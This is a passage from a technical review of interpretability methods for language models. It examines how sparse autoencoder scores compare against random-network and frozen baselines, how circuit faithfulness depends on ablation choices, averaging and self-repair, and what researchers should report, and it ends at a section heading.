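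Entropy separated the variants well when plotted for individual latents. In the randomized networks, latents with higher entropy, which responded to more tokens, usually had lower interpretability scores. The trained network also had latents with both high entropy and high scores, meaning that they responded to many different words with something in common. An average over 100 latents hides this group. In Pythia-6.9B, the trained model's scores fell in the later layers, where its latents became less tied to single tokens.

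A failed control of this kind shows that the score is insufficient evidence for the claim, not that the features are false. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs on trained transformers capture nothing beyond what they capture on random ones, and they tested one family of models and one pipeline for writing descriptions. A latent with a high score may still correspond to something the model learned, but the researcher needs other evidence to distinguish it from a latent for the word "Stark".

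### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Randomizing the transformer tests whether a score depends on what the language model learned. Korznikov and colleagues tested how much depends on what the SAE learned by keeping the trained language model and limiting what the SAE could learn in three baselines. In the frozen-decoder baseline, the decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns when to use them. In the frozen-encoder baseline, the activation patterns are random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder. In the soft-frozen-decoder baseline, the decoder's directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

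In the main comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 versus 0.90 for fully trained SAEs on automated interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on causal editing. The probing score measures how well a single latent predicts a concept, such as positive reviews, using the latent that best separated examples of that concept. The causal editing test swaps latents between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

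The headline figures come from different baselines, and no single one matched the trained SAE throughout. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
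| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained and frozen SAEs, using three seeds on two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B. Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Saying that frozen SAEs "match" trained ones is therefore too strong, although the gaps were often small. With only three seeds, a nonsignificant gap also isn't enough to conclude that the two are equally good.

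Some of the apparent ties are uninformative. The editing score averages how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. One baseline on Llama had an explained variance of zero and still scored 0.485. On layer 19 of Gemma, trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so editing barely worked for any of them. A tie with a null model is informative only if the real method scores well above 0.5. On layer 12 it did, so the tie with the soft-frozen decoder there is informative.

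The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random, because training can move each direction until its cosine similarity to its starting point falls to 0.8. At that limit, it can have a similarity of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ to any direction at right angles to the starting point. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could give every latent a substantial learned part. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of being able to reach a given true feature, but this rules out only close alignment, not partial alignment. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, so the learned part can't explain the whole result.

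The strength of the baseline also depends on how the random directions are drawn. On layer 12, the frozen decoder's explained variance was 0.43 with directions spread evenly over all dimensions and 0.57 with directions drawn to match the covariance of real activations, so the second version is harder to beat. Korznikov and colleagues recommend the second version for frozen decoders in their checklist for new SAE designs. They also recommend training all three baselines on the same data, using several seeds, and reading the gap for each metric separately.

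Frozen SAEs had latents for abstract ideas, including one for words about kindness. This is consistent with the finding that randomized networks mostly yield single-token latents, because the language model here was trained. Related text already has similar activations in a trained model, so even a random direction can pick out a meaningful group, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. Korznikov and colleagues also note that with 73,728 latents, some will correlate with a concept by chance.

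### A test with 99 random networks

To show how easily such results arise, Méloux and colleagues ran 300 film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. Many of its layers had components that correlated with sentiment at $p < 0.05$. They deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they expect that doing so would remove these correlations. A simple probe on the same random model also predicted sentiment better than chance. A correction wouldn't remove that result, because the probe's accuracy is real even though the model was untrained.

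Their solution is to compare the trained model with many random ones. The researcher computes a score $T_{\text{obs}}$ on the trained model, repeats the whole analysis on $B$ random networks, and counts how many do at least as well:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

The added 1 counts the trained network as one of the $B + 1$ networks being ranked. If it were no different from the controls, it would be equally likely to have any rank.

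In a hypothetical example, a probe on the trained model reaches 82% accuracy. Probes on 99 random networks average 74%, with a standard deviation of 2 points and a maximum of 79%. None of the random networks reaches 82%, so $p = (1 + 0)/100 = 0.01$. If three had reached it, $p$ would be 0.04. With 99 random networks, 0.01 is the smallest possible p-value, so the trained model would get the same p-value with an accuracy of 99%.

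Reports therefore need an effect size next to the p-value. The trained model beats the random average by 8 points, or $8/2 = 4$ standard deviations. It beats guessing by 32 points, but the random networks already account for 24 of those. Suppose instead that the trained model had reached only 76% and the random networks had varied less, with a standard deviation of half a point and a maximum of 75.5%. The p-value would still be 0.01 and the gap would still be 4 standard deviations, but training would have added just 2 points. Readers need the gap in the original units to judge whether the difference matters.

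If the researcher tests 12 layers, 99 random networks are too few for a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance threshold to $0.05/12 \approx 0.004$. Reaching that threshold takes at least 239 random networks. Alternatively, the researcher can record only the best layer's score for every network, trained and random, and run a single test on those scores.

Méloux and colleagues applied the test with 100 random networks. On film reviews, probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on random networks, although the later layers showed a clear upward trend. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. They also reproduced, in Pythia-160M, a well-known result in which a probe predicts the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. For comparison,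 they randomized the layers and kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38. By the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, though its $R^2$ was only slightly higher. The trained layers add spatial information, but much of the information the probe detects was already in the embeddings.

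### Structure in random networks

One reply to all these controls is that a random network isn't an empty one. It transforms its inputs in a structured way and keeps much of the information in them. Heap and colleagues give a simple version of the argument. Suppose that an activation is a sparse mixture of features, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is mostly zeros, the columns of $D$ are the features' directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

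$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

This is the same sparse mixture with new directions, so an SAE might recover $z$ from it too. In toy experiments, random networks with a nonlinear layer also made their outputs easier to describe sparsely, whether or not the inputs had sparse features. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect explains their results on Pythia.

This reply explains why probes and SAEs succeed on random networks, and it is enough to defend a modest claim. If a researcher claims only that part of speech can be decoded from a layer, a random network with the same accuracy doesn't refute that. Méloux and colleagues make this point about the BERT layers that failed their test. But the reply doesn't defend the claim that the model learned to compute part of speech, because testing that claim requires subtracting the structure that is also present with random weights.

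In defense of SAEs, one commenter in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* argues that the scores are similar because randomized networks still produce single-token latents, which are the easiest kind to describe. The discussion also quotes a control from Anthropic's first SAE paper, in 2023, where SAEs on a one-layer model with random weights found many latents for single tokens such as "span" and "file". Anthropic's researchers couldn't make sense of most of the other latents, and concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. The entropy results of Heap and colleagues support this conclusion and suggest that the fault lies more in the metric than in SAEs.

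Other scores do separate trained from random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in the raw dimensions of three language models, using a score where 0.5 is chance. Qwen 3.5-4B scored 0.80 when trained and 0.61 with random weights, Gemma 3-4B scored 0.76 and 0.60, and Mistral 7B scored 0.84 and 0.68. Of 175 features, none reached the paper's threshold of 0.75 in the random Qwen and Gemma models, but 11 did in the random Mistral model. The random models still had about 36% of the trained model's margin over chance for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 52% for Mistral. The paper attributes this to similarities between token embeddings that survive random layers. It used only one random seed, so these percentages are uncertain.

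### Stronger comparisons than a random network

Méloux and colleagues call correcting dead salmons "a low bar". We already know that a trained network differs from a random one, so rejecting the hypothesis that they are the same achieves little. Training changes the scale of the activations and the treatment of common and rare words, among other things, and any of these changes could raise a score even if the claimed mechanism is absent. Méloux and colleagues suggest more targeted null models, such as checkpoints from partway through training or networks with only one block reinitialized. Another option is to apply a random rotation to the activations. This scrambles the individual neurons but preserves all distances between activations, so an ordinary linear probe performs equally well afterwards. The rotation is therefore a useful control for claims about single neurons, but not for claims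 about linear decodability.

A network trained on different data is a more demanding control than one with random weights. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) measured how well small models' activations predict recordings of human brain responses to language. It used random-weight models to test whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted readout. For its main question, it compared models trained on children's stories with models trained in the same way on computer code. Training in general can't explain a difference between these two groups, so such a difference is better evidence of how the content of the training text matters.

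Controls can also come from inside the trained system. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* studied a small network that forecasts implied volatility, the size of future price swings that option prices suggest. A standard SAE analysis found five families of concepts that were stable across seeds, and probes recovered four of the underlying quantities with an $R^2$ between 0.27 and 0.49. The researchers then replaced the activations of the chosen latents and compared the effect on the forecast with that of replacing random latents in the same SAE. Only the family for moneyness (how an option's strike price compares with the market price) had a larger effect than its control, 4.49 times as large. Probes could find the other concepts in the network, but the experiment gave no evidence that its forecasts depended on them.

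## Testing causal claims by changing the model's activations

If ablating a Name Mover Head in GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference on indirect object identification (IOI), the head mattered on the sentences tested, relative to the activation that replaced it. The larger claim that a circuit of 26 heads carries out the task needs several experiments, because a circuit can pass one test and fail another.

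### Five properties of a circuit

| Property | What has to be true | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The circuit can do the task without the rest of the model | Ablate everything outside the circuit and compare performance with the full model's |
| Necessity | The model can't do the task without the circuit | Ablate the circuit, keep the rest, and see whether performance collapses |
| Completeness | The circuit includes every component that the model uses for the task | Ablate the same members of the circuit in the full model and in the circuit alone, and see whether the two still behave alike |
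| Minimality | Every component in the circuit contributes | Remove components one at a time and see whether performance changes |
| Specificity | The circuit matters more for this task than for others | Ablate it and measure the damage to other tasks, or compare it with the circuits for those tasks |

Faithfulness scores, such as the 87% for the IOI circuit, measure sufficiency, so a circuit can score well and still be incomplete. If the IOI circuit had left out the Backup Name Mover Heads, which take over when the ordinary Name Movers fail, it would still score well on ordinary sentences. Ablating the Name Movers in both the circuit and the full model would reveal the omission, because the model would still name Mary and the circuit would not. Backups also complicate minimality, because removing a single Name Mover may change little while the others still work. Wang and colleagues therefore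 counted a head as useful if removing it made a difference once some other heads had been removed. Their circuit did much better on these criteria than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but it failed the most demanding tests.

Recent papers usually measure faithfulness relative to a model with everything ablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it as

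$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C,x) - m(\emptyset,x)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M,x) - m(\emptyset,x)]}$$

where $m$ is the output measure, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit alone and $\emptyset$ is the fully ablated model. The IOI circuit's 87% is the simpler ratio of 3.10 to 3.56, with nothing subtracted. If the fully ablated model still favored the right name by 0.5 (an invented figure), the same circuit would score 85% on the newer formula.

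The names of the other properties are less settled. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses "completeness" for the same ratio computed after ablating the circuit itself, so a perfect circuit has a completeness of 0. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats necessity and completeness as one property. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit's "kill" score as the effect of removing it divided by the effect of ablating every candidate component, so the ideal score is 1.

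Circuits that score well on sufficiency may not score well on necessity. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their circuit-finding method, which searches for components whose removal hurts performance, with Matryoshka Attribution, which searches for components that work when everything else is ablated. Across 15 combinations of model and task, Matryoshka Attribution found the more faithful circuit in eight, but its circuit had the lower kill score, a measure of necessity, in 12.

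### Six choices behind one score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices a researcher makes in any circuit ablation. They surveyed seven well-known papers and found no two with the same six choices. They then varied three of the choices on the IOI circuit.

| Choice | Options | Effect on the IOI score |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, attention heads and MLP blocks, neurons, sparse features | Not varied |
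| Type of component | Nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output | Much higher with edges than with nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, or a value from another prompt | Lower with values from another prompt than with averages |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those that the circuit's description singles out | Lower when ablating at all positions |
| Direction | Put corrupted activations into a normal run, or normal activations into a corrupted run | Not varied |
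| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Not varied |

A node is a component such as an attention head, and an edge is the connection from one component to a later one. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Miller and colleagues ablated edges and followed the token positions in the circuit's description, the closest match to the original hypothesis, and got a median score well over 100%. This means the circuit alone favored "Mary" more strongly than the full model did. A score above 100% is also a failure to reproduce the model, though a reader who assumes that higher is better could mistake it for a success.

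A "corrupted" prompt resembles the normal one but lacks the information the task depends on. For IOI, Miller and colleagues used the same sentences with three unrelated names. Resample ablation replaces activations with values from such a prompt, which can add misleading information as well as remove what the task needs. In another of their cases, Pythia-2.8B recalls whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced all the activations with averages, the model was right about a third of the time, as it would be by guessing. With resample ablation, both the fully ablated model and the proposed circuit scored 0%, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and the inserted activations pointed to that sport.

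Papers report the results of two different interventions as faithfulness, but a good score means something different for each. In one, the researcher runs the normal prompt and corrupts everything outside the circuit, so information about the normal prompt can reach the output only through the circuit. In the other, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt and restores the circuit's normal activations, so that information can also leave the circuit and travel along edges that the hypothesis doesn't include.

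Smaller details also affected the IOI score. It was higher for sentences with the names in the order "John … Mary … John" than for those with "Mary … John … John". It also rose steadily with the number of three-name sentences used to compute the averages, of which Wang and colleagues used about seven per template. Their 87% is correct for one combination of choices. With other combinations, Miller and colleagues obtained scores below 0% and above 100% for the same circuit, and they think such scores might have led Wang and colleagues to include different edges.

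### Averaging over prompts

Researchers also have to decide how to combine scores from many prompts. Suppose that the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. One can average first and then divide:

$$\frac{(3+2)/2}{(4+1)/2} = \frac{2.5}{2.5} = 100\%$$

Or one can divide first and then average:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3}{4} + \frac{2}{1}\right) = \frac{75\% + 200\%}{2} = 137.5\%$$

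The first number, a ratio of means, makes the circuit look perfect because its errors, 1 on each prompt, are in opposite directions and cancel. The second, a mean of ratios, gives the most weight to the prompt on which the full model had the smallest difference. If that difference were 0.01 and the circuit's were 2, the prompt would score 20,000%.

Wang and colleagues used the ratio of means, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher percentages for the IOI circuit when they switched to the mean of ratios. Researchers still use both methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* takes a ratio of means, while *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, averages the ratios for individual prompts. The two papers' faithfulness figures therefore aren't directly comparable, even though both subtract the fully ablated model's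 score.

The ratio of means is more stable, but it should be reported with a measure of spread. Miller and colleagues found a wide range of scores on individual IOI prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit reproduces the model's behavior on average but not on many individual prompts. A claim about how the model completes a particular prompt therefore needs the score for that prompt.

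Automated methods produce circuits of many sizes, and summarizing their scores in one number adds another layer of averaging. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example with two rankings of components in the language model Qwen3-1.7B. The first gives fairly faithful circuits from the smallest sizes on. The second gives circuits that aren't faithful until they include about 1% of the model's components, and then overshoot. The second ranking scores higher by the area under the faithfulness curve (1.01 to 0.94), but the first scores higher (0.76 to 0.59) when small circuits get more weight and overshooting gets no credit.

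### When the ablation defines the task

None of these methods has to be the single correct way to measure a circuit, even in a network whose algorithm is known. Miller and colleagues show why, using a tiny transformer that Tracr compiled from a program. At each position in a string of letters, the transformer outputs the share of letters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w", it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4.

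The model uses one connection, from the input to an attention head, only for each token's position in the string. Positions are numbered the same way in every string, so replacing the activation on this connection with its value from another string doesn't change the output. The connection is therefore not part of the circuit according to resample ablation. But replacing the activation with zeros removes the positions and makes the model fail, so the connection is essential according to zero ablation.

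Both answers are right, because the two methods test different things. Zero ablation counts keeping track of position as part of the task, whereas resample ablation treats position as given. The same choice arises in the IOI task. Averaging activations over similar sentences preserves the information that the next word should be a name. Averages therefore work for studying how GPT-2 small picks between the two names, but studying how it comes to predict a name at all requires zero ablation.

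The choice of ablation also affects comparisons between automated methods. The developers of ACDC, which tests connections one by one, scored it and two other methods against an answer key based on zero ablation, although all three methods used or approximated resample ablation. None fully recovered the key. When Miller and colleagues used a key based on resample ablation and adapted the other two methods to work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly. A method can therefore do badly on a benchmark with known circuits only because the benchmark's designers used a different ablation.

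### Activations the model never produces

Ablating a component can put a network in a state that no input would cause and that it never encountered in training. Performance may then drop because the state is unusual rather than because the component is missing. Zero is the most arbitrary replacement value, because later layers may rely on the component's average activation. Wang and colleagues found that replacing activations with zero gave noisy results.

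Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, traced one such side effect to normalization. Before converting the residual stream into logits, a transformer divides it by a measure of its size, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else in it larger. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, this happened 91% of the time with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the model's last layer, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head had been supporting that token. No later component could have caused the increase, so it came from the rescaling alone.

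Replacing activations with their average is less disruptive, but an average of many activations may not resemble any one of them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of networks trained to have mostly zero weights, acknowledges that mean ablation can take a model outside its normal range and remove variation it depends on. The paper uses mean ablation anyway. In early experiments, good scores were much easier to get with activation patching, but the circuits were unsatisfying, and mean ablation gave much more complete ones. Patching leaves whatever the two prompts share unchanged, so a circuit can score well even if it omits the parts that process this shared information.

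Every replacement has some side effect, so the best protection is to try more than one. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating a group of attention heads reduced its accuracy on these altered sums to 0% and restored ordinary addition to 100%. The result was the same whether the replacement values were zeros, averages or chosen separately for each prompt, so the choice of replacement can't explain it. But this agreement doesn't rule out every artifact. For example, all three replacements could act through a pathway that is normally dormant.

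### Backup components and the hydra effect

A component can matter a great deal in normal operation even if ablating it has almost no effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) named this after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The paper compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

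On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, McGrath and colleagues found that for most layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the layer's own contribution to the answer, even though ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logits. At that rate, a layer that contributes 2 logits to the answer would seem to contribute only 0.6 when ablated.

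Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation, and the cause is still unclear.

Rushing and Nanda measured the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

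where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They found self-repair in many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied so much from token to token that no simple correction, such as adding back 70%, would work. On some tokens, the model did better without the head. Possibly 30% of the repair came from the rescaling by LayerNorm, which involves no backup component at all.

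In IOI, self-repair can reverse the order in which ablation ranks heads by importance. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated each group of heads on its own, the Backup Name Movers had an effect of 0.74 and the ordinary Name Movers only 0.14. They then repeated the ablations while holding some of the later components at their normal values, so that those components couldn't compensate. Averaged over many choices of which components to hold, the effect was 1.16 for the Name Movers and 0.60 for the backups.

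Philosophers of causation illustrate this problem with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later. Her throw therefore makes no difference to whether the bottle breaks, unless we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never touched it.

Pinning helps show how a head contributes when the model runs normally, but it is less useful to someone who wants to disable a behavior, because they need to know what happens when the backups can respond. It also didn't reliably improve the search for circuits. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues pinned all eligible later components during the search, the circuits they found were worse on every measure in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, the circuits were more specific to their tasks but less faithful and less necessary.

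### Null hypotheses and random circuits

Faithfulness scores have no obvious passing mark, so it's unclear whether 87% is good enough. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned the properties of a good circuit into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. In the three strict tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes when the data don't reject that hypothesis.

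The equivalence test counts the prompts on which the circuit outperforms the full model. If the two are equally good, each should win about half the time. With a tolerance of $\epsilon = 0.1$, the null hypothesis is

$$H_0: \left| P(\text{circuit outperforms model}) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| < \epsilon$$

The independence test uses the model's performance after the researcher ablates the circuit. If the circuit performed all of the computation for the task, the ablated model should do no better on prompts where the full model scores well than on prompts where the full model scores poorly. Shi and colleagues measured the dependence between the full and ablated models' scores, then shuffled the pairing many times to estimate how much dependence would arise by chance.

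For the minimality test, they removed each edge of the circuit in turn and recorded how much the score changed. For comparison, they added a random path to the circuit, which they assumed was irrelevant, and removed one of the new edges. They counted a circuit edge as unnecessary if removing it changed the score no more than removing the new edge did, after a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges.

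Two more flexible tests compare the circuit with 100 random circuits, and here the circuit passes if the null hypothesis is rejected. In the sufficiency test, the circuit must be more faithful than random circuits at least 90% of the time, which at the 5% significance level requires beating at least 96 of the 100. In the partial necessity test, ablating the circuit must do more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size.

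| Test | Two Tracr circuits | Induction | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence (share of prompts on which the circuit wins) | Pass | Fail (3%) | Fail (24%) | Fail (7%) | Fail (10%) |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Sufficiency: size of random circuits that it beats, as a share of the model | – | 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
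| Partial necessity, against edges outside the circuit | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Partial necessity, against edges from the whole model | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The induction circuit continues repeated sequences, the greater-than circuit completes a year range such as "from 1973 to 19…", and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. According to the caption of Shi and colleagues' table for the strict tests, a tick means that the null hypothesis was rejected. In their text, however, they count a retained null as a pass, and the results for the known Tracr circuits make sense only if a tick means the null was retained. Their account of the docstring circuit is inconsistent, because they report in the main text that it passed the minimality test but in the appendix that fewer than half of its edges were significant.

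No circuit from a trained model passed all three strict tests. However, the equivalence test counts how often a circuit outperforms the model and ignores by how much, so a circuit that was only 1% worse on every prompt would fail. The minimality failures are more informative, because Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of those of the IOI circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

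Passing can also be weak evidence, because a test with few prompts rarely rejects a circuit. A circuit that wins on 30% of prompts passes the equivalence test with 10 prompts ($p \approx 0.44$) but fails it with 100 ($p \approx 0.02$). Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss a real departure from the ideal. The induction circuit was the only one from a trained model to pass the independence test, and its dataset had just 40 text sequences.

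Random circuits of the same size are easy to beat because most of them lack some connection that the task needs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of equal size, and every circuit beat all 100. Shi and colleagues made the test harder by using larger random circuits. The IOI circuit beat random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges, which is stronger evidence than beating random circuits of its own size.

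They also found a reason not to rely on necessity tests alone. On the IOI and greater-than tasks, ablating the proposed circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This happened when they replaced activations with values from corrupted prompts but not when they used zeros, so the size of the damage depended partly on the choice of prompts.

### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far can show that a head matters, but not that it does what the researcher thinks it does. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* also tests the hypothesis about what a component computes. Such a hypothesis implies that some activations are interchangeable, so researchers can swap them and check whether the model's behavior stays the same.

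Suppose someone claims that a component detects whether a number is even. If this is all it contributes, a researcher should be able to run the model on 18, replace the component's activation with its activation on 4, and get the same output. If performance drops, the component was passing on something besides evenness. In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads supposedly keep the Name Movers from attending to the repeated name. If they do this using only the name's position, the model should still answer "Mary" when their activations are replaced with those from a sentence that has different names but the repeated name in the same position.

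A full causal scrub simultaneously makes every swap the hypothesis permits, inside and outside the circuit. It treats every path from input to output separately, so one component can receive different replacements on different paths. Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the full procedure impractical. Most circuit papers use simpler versions that test only whether a component or connection matters.

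Few explanations of trained models would pass full causal scrubbing. The circuits in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* don't, even though the networks were trained to be easier to interpret. A pass is stronger evidence when the hypothesis allows more swaps, and a vague hypothesis allows few. For example, someone who claims only that a head "depends on the whole sentence" can't swap anything between different sentences, so the test can't fail.

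### Consistency and specificity

A circuit that passes tests of necessity and sufficiency may still not describe how the model performs a particular task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether the same components recur across examples of a task, and whether those components matter more for that task than for others. They studied five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about colors, and two sets of science exam questions.

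For each of 1,000 examples per task, they listed the 10% of components with the highest scores from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching. The task's circuit was the set of components that appeared in at least half of these lists. This circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's list when the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they were individual MLP neurons.

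Removing a tenth of a model's components will usually hurt it, whichever ones they are. Li and Subramani therefore also ablated a random control set from outside the circuit, with the same number of attention heads and the same number of MLP blocks. Their measure of necessity is

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without control set} - \text{accuracy without circuit}}{\text{accuracy of full model}}$$

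If a model with 90% accuracy drops to 80% without the control set and to 20% without the circuit, necessity is $(80 - 20)/90 = 0.67$. Matching component types matters because MLP blocks made up most of some circuits (over 90% in the two Gemma models), so random sets of mainly attention heads would have been a weak control. Most of the circuits were clearly necessary by this measure, though not those for Boolean logic.

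To measure specificity, they compared how much accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit with the average it lost when they ablated the other five tasks' circuits. For heads and MLP blocks, the gap was only 0.7 percentage points, so ablating another task's circuit was almost as harmful as ablating the task's own. For neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. Circuits of heads and blocks were thus consistent but not specific, while the reverse was true of neuron circuits. Sparse autoencoder latents, which they tried in one model, behaved much like neurons.

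The circuits for different tasks shared most of their components. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits contained the same 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Li and Subramani's results suggest that the circuits overlap because the model needs those blocks for nearly everything. Some earlier studies had instead taken shared components as a sign that two tasks use the same algorithm. Li and Subramani also allow that general-purpose components could be worth studying for their own sake.

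The low specificity may be due more to MLP blocks than to components in general. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied only attention heads and measured specificity as the damage to the target task minus the average damage to other tasks, so 0 means no specificity and 1 is ideal. Circuits found by exact patching of single heads averaged 0.47. The study used a different output measure and favored small circuits, so this result isn't directly comparable with the low specificity above, but it does indicate that some circuits of heads are specific. Specificity also depends on how the circuit is found. In Qwen3-1.7B, one version of EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill scores for four of five tasks, yet on three of the five its circuits did more damage to the other tasks than to the target task.

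Li and Subramani repeated their analysis with relevance patching, another gradient-based method. It gave the same broad contrast, with 78.4% reuse and a gap of 5.4 points for heads and blocks, but picked out different components. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did, which is another reason not to call one method's result "the" circuit.

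Most of these ablations replaced activations with zeros. Replacing them with averages instead produced accuracy losses for heads and blocks that were almost perfectly correlated with the original losses ($r = 0.97$), so the replacement value doesn't explain the pattern. Larger models and tasks with several steps might behave differently.

### What to report

An adequate report of the IOI circuit's faithfulness would read: "We replaced every attention head outside the circuit with its average over three-name sentences from the same template, and kept the circuit's heads only at their listed token positions. The mean logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56." This states all six choices and the order of averaging, so anyone who disagrees with a choice can change it and rerun the test.

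The test should match the claim. Miller and colleagues recommend ablating edges to test a circuit made of edges. If the circuit specifies token positions, they recommend testing it at those positions. They also recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average. A histogram of scores for individual prompts would show those cases and whether errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. When the choice of replacement value for an ablated activation is a matter of judgment, repeating the test with a second value shows whether the result depends on that choice.

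Researchers who claim that a circuit is necessary should report the effect of ablating it alongside the effect of ablating random sets of the same size and component type. If ablating a component has little effect, they should also report its direct effect before calling it unimportant, since a backup may have taken over. A name such as "the IOI circuit" implies that the circuit is specific to that task, so researchers should include at least one unrelated task as a control. Few of these additions take much computing time. Shi and colleagues' software can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on a single graphics processor.

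## Ruling out rival explanations that fit equally well

Even if a circuit is faithful, beats random circuits and has no useless parts, a different circuit in the same model might do just as well on all of those tests. A researcher who found only the first would have no reason to suspect that the second existed.

### Two pathways, two faithful circuits

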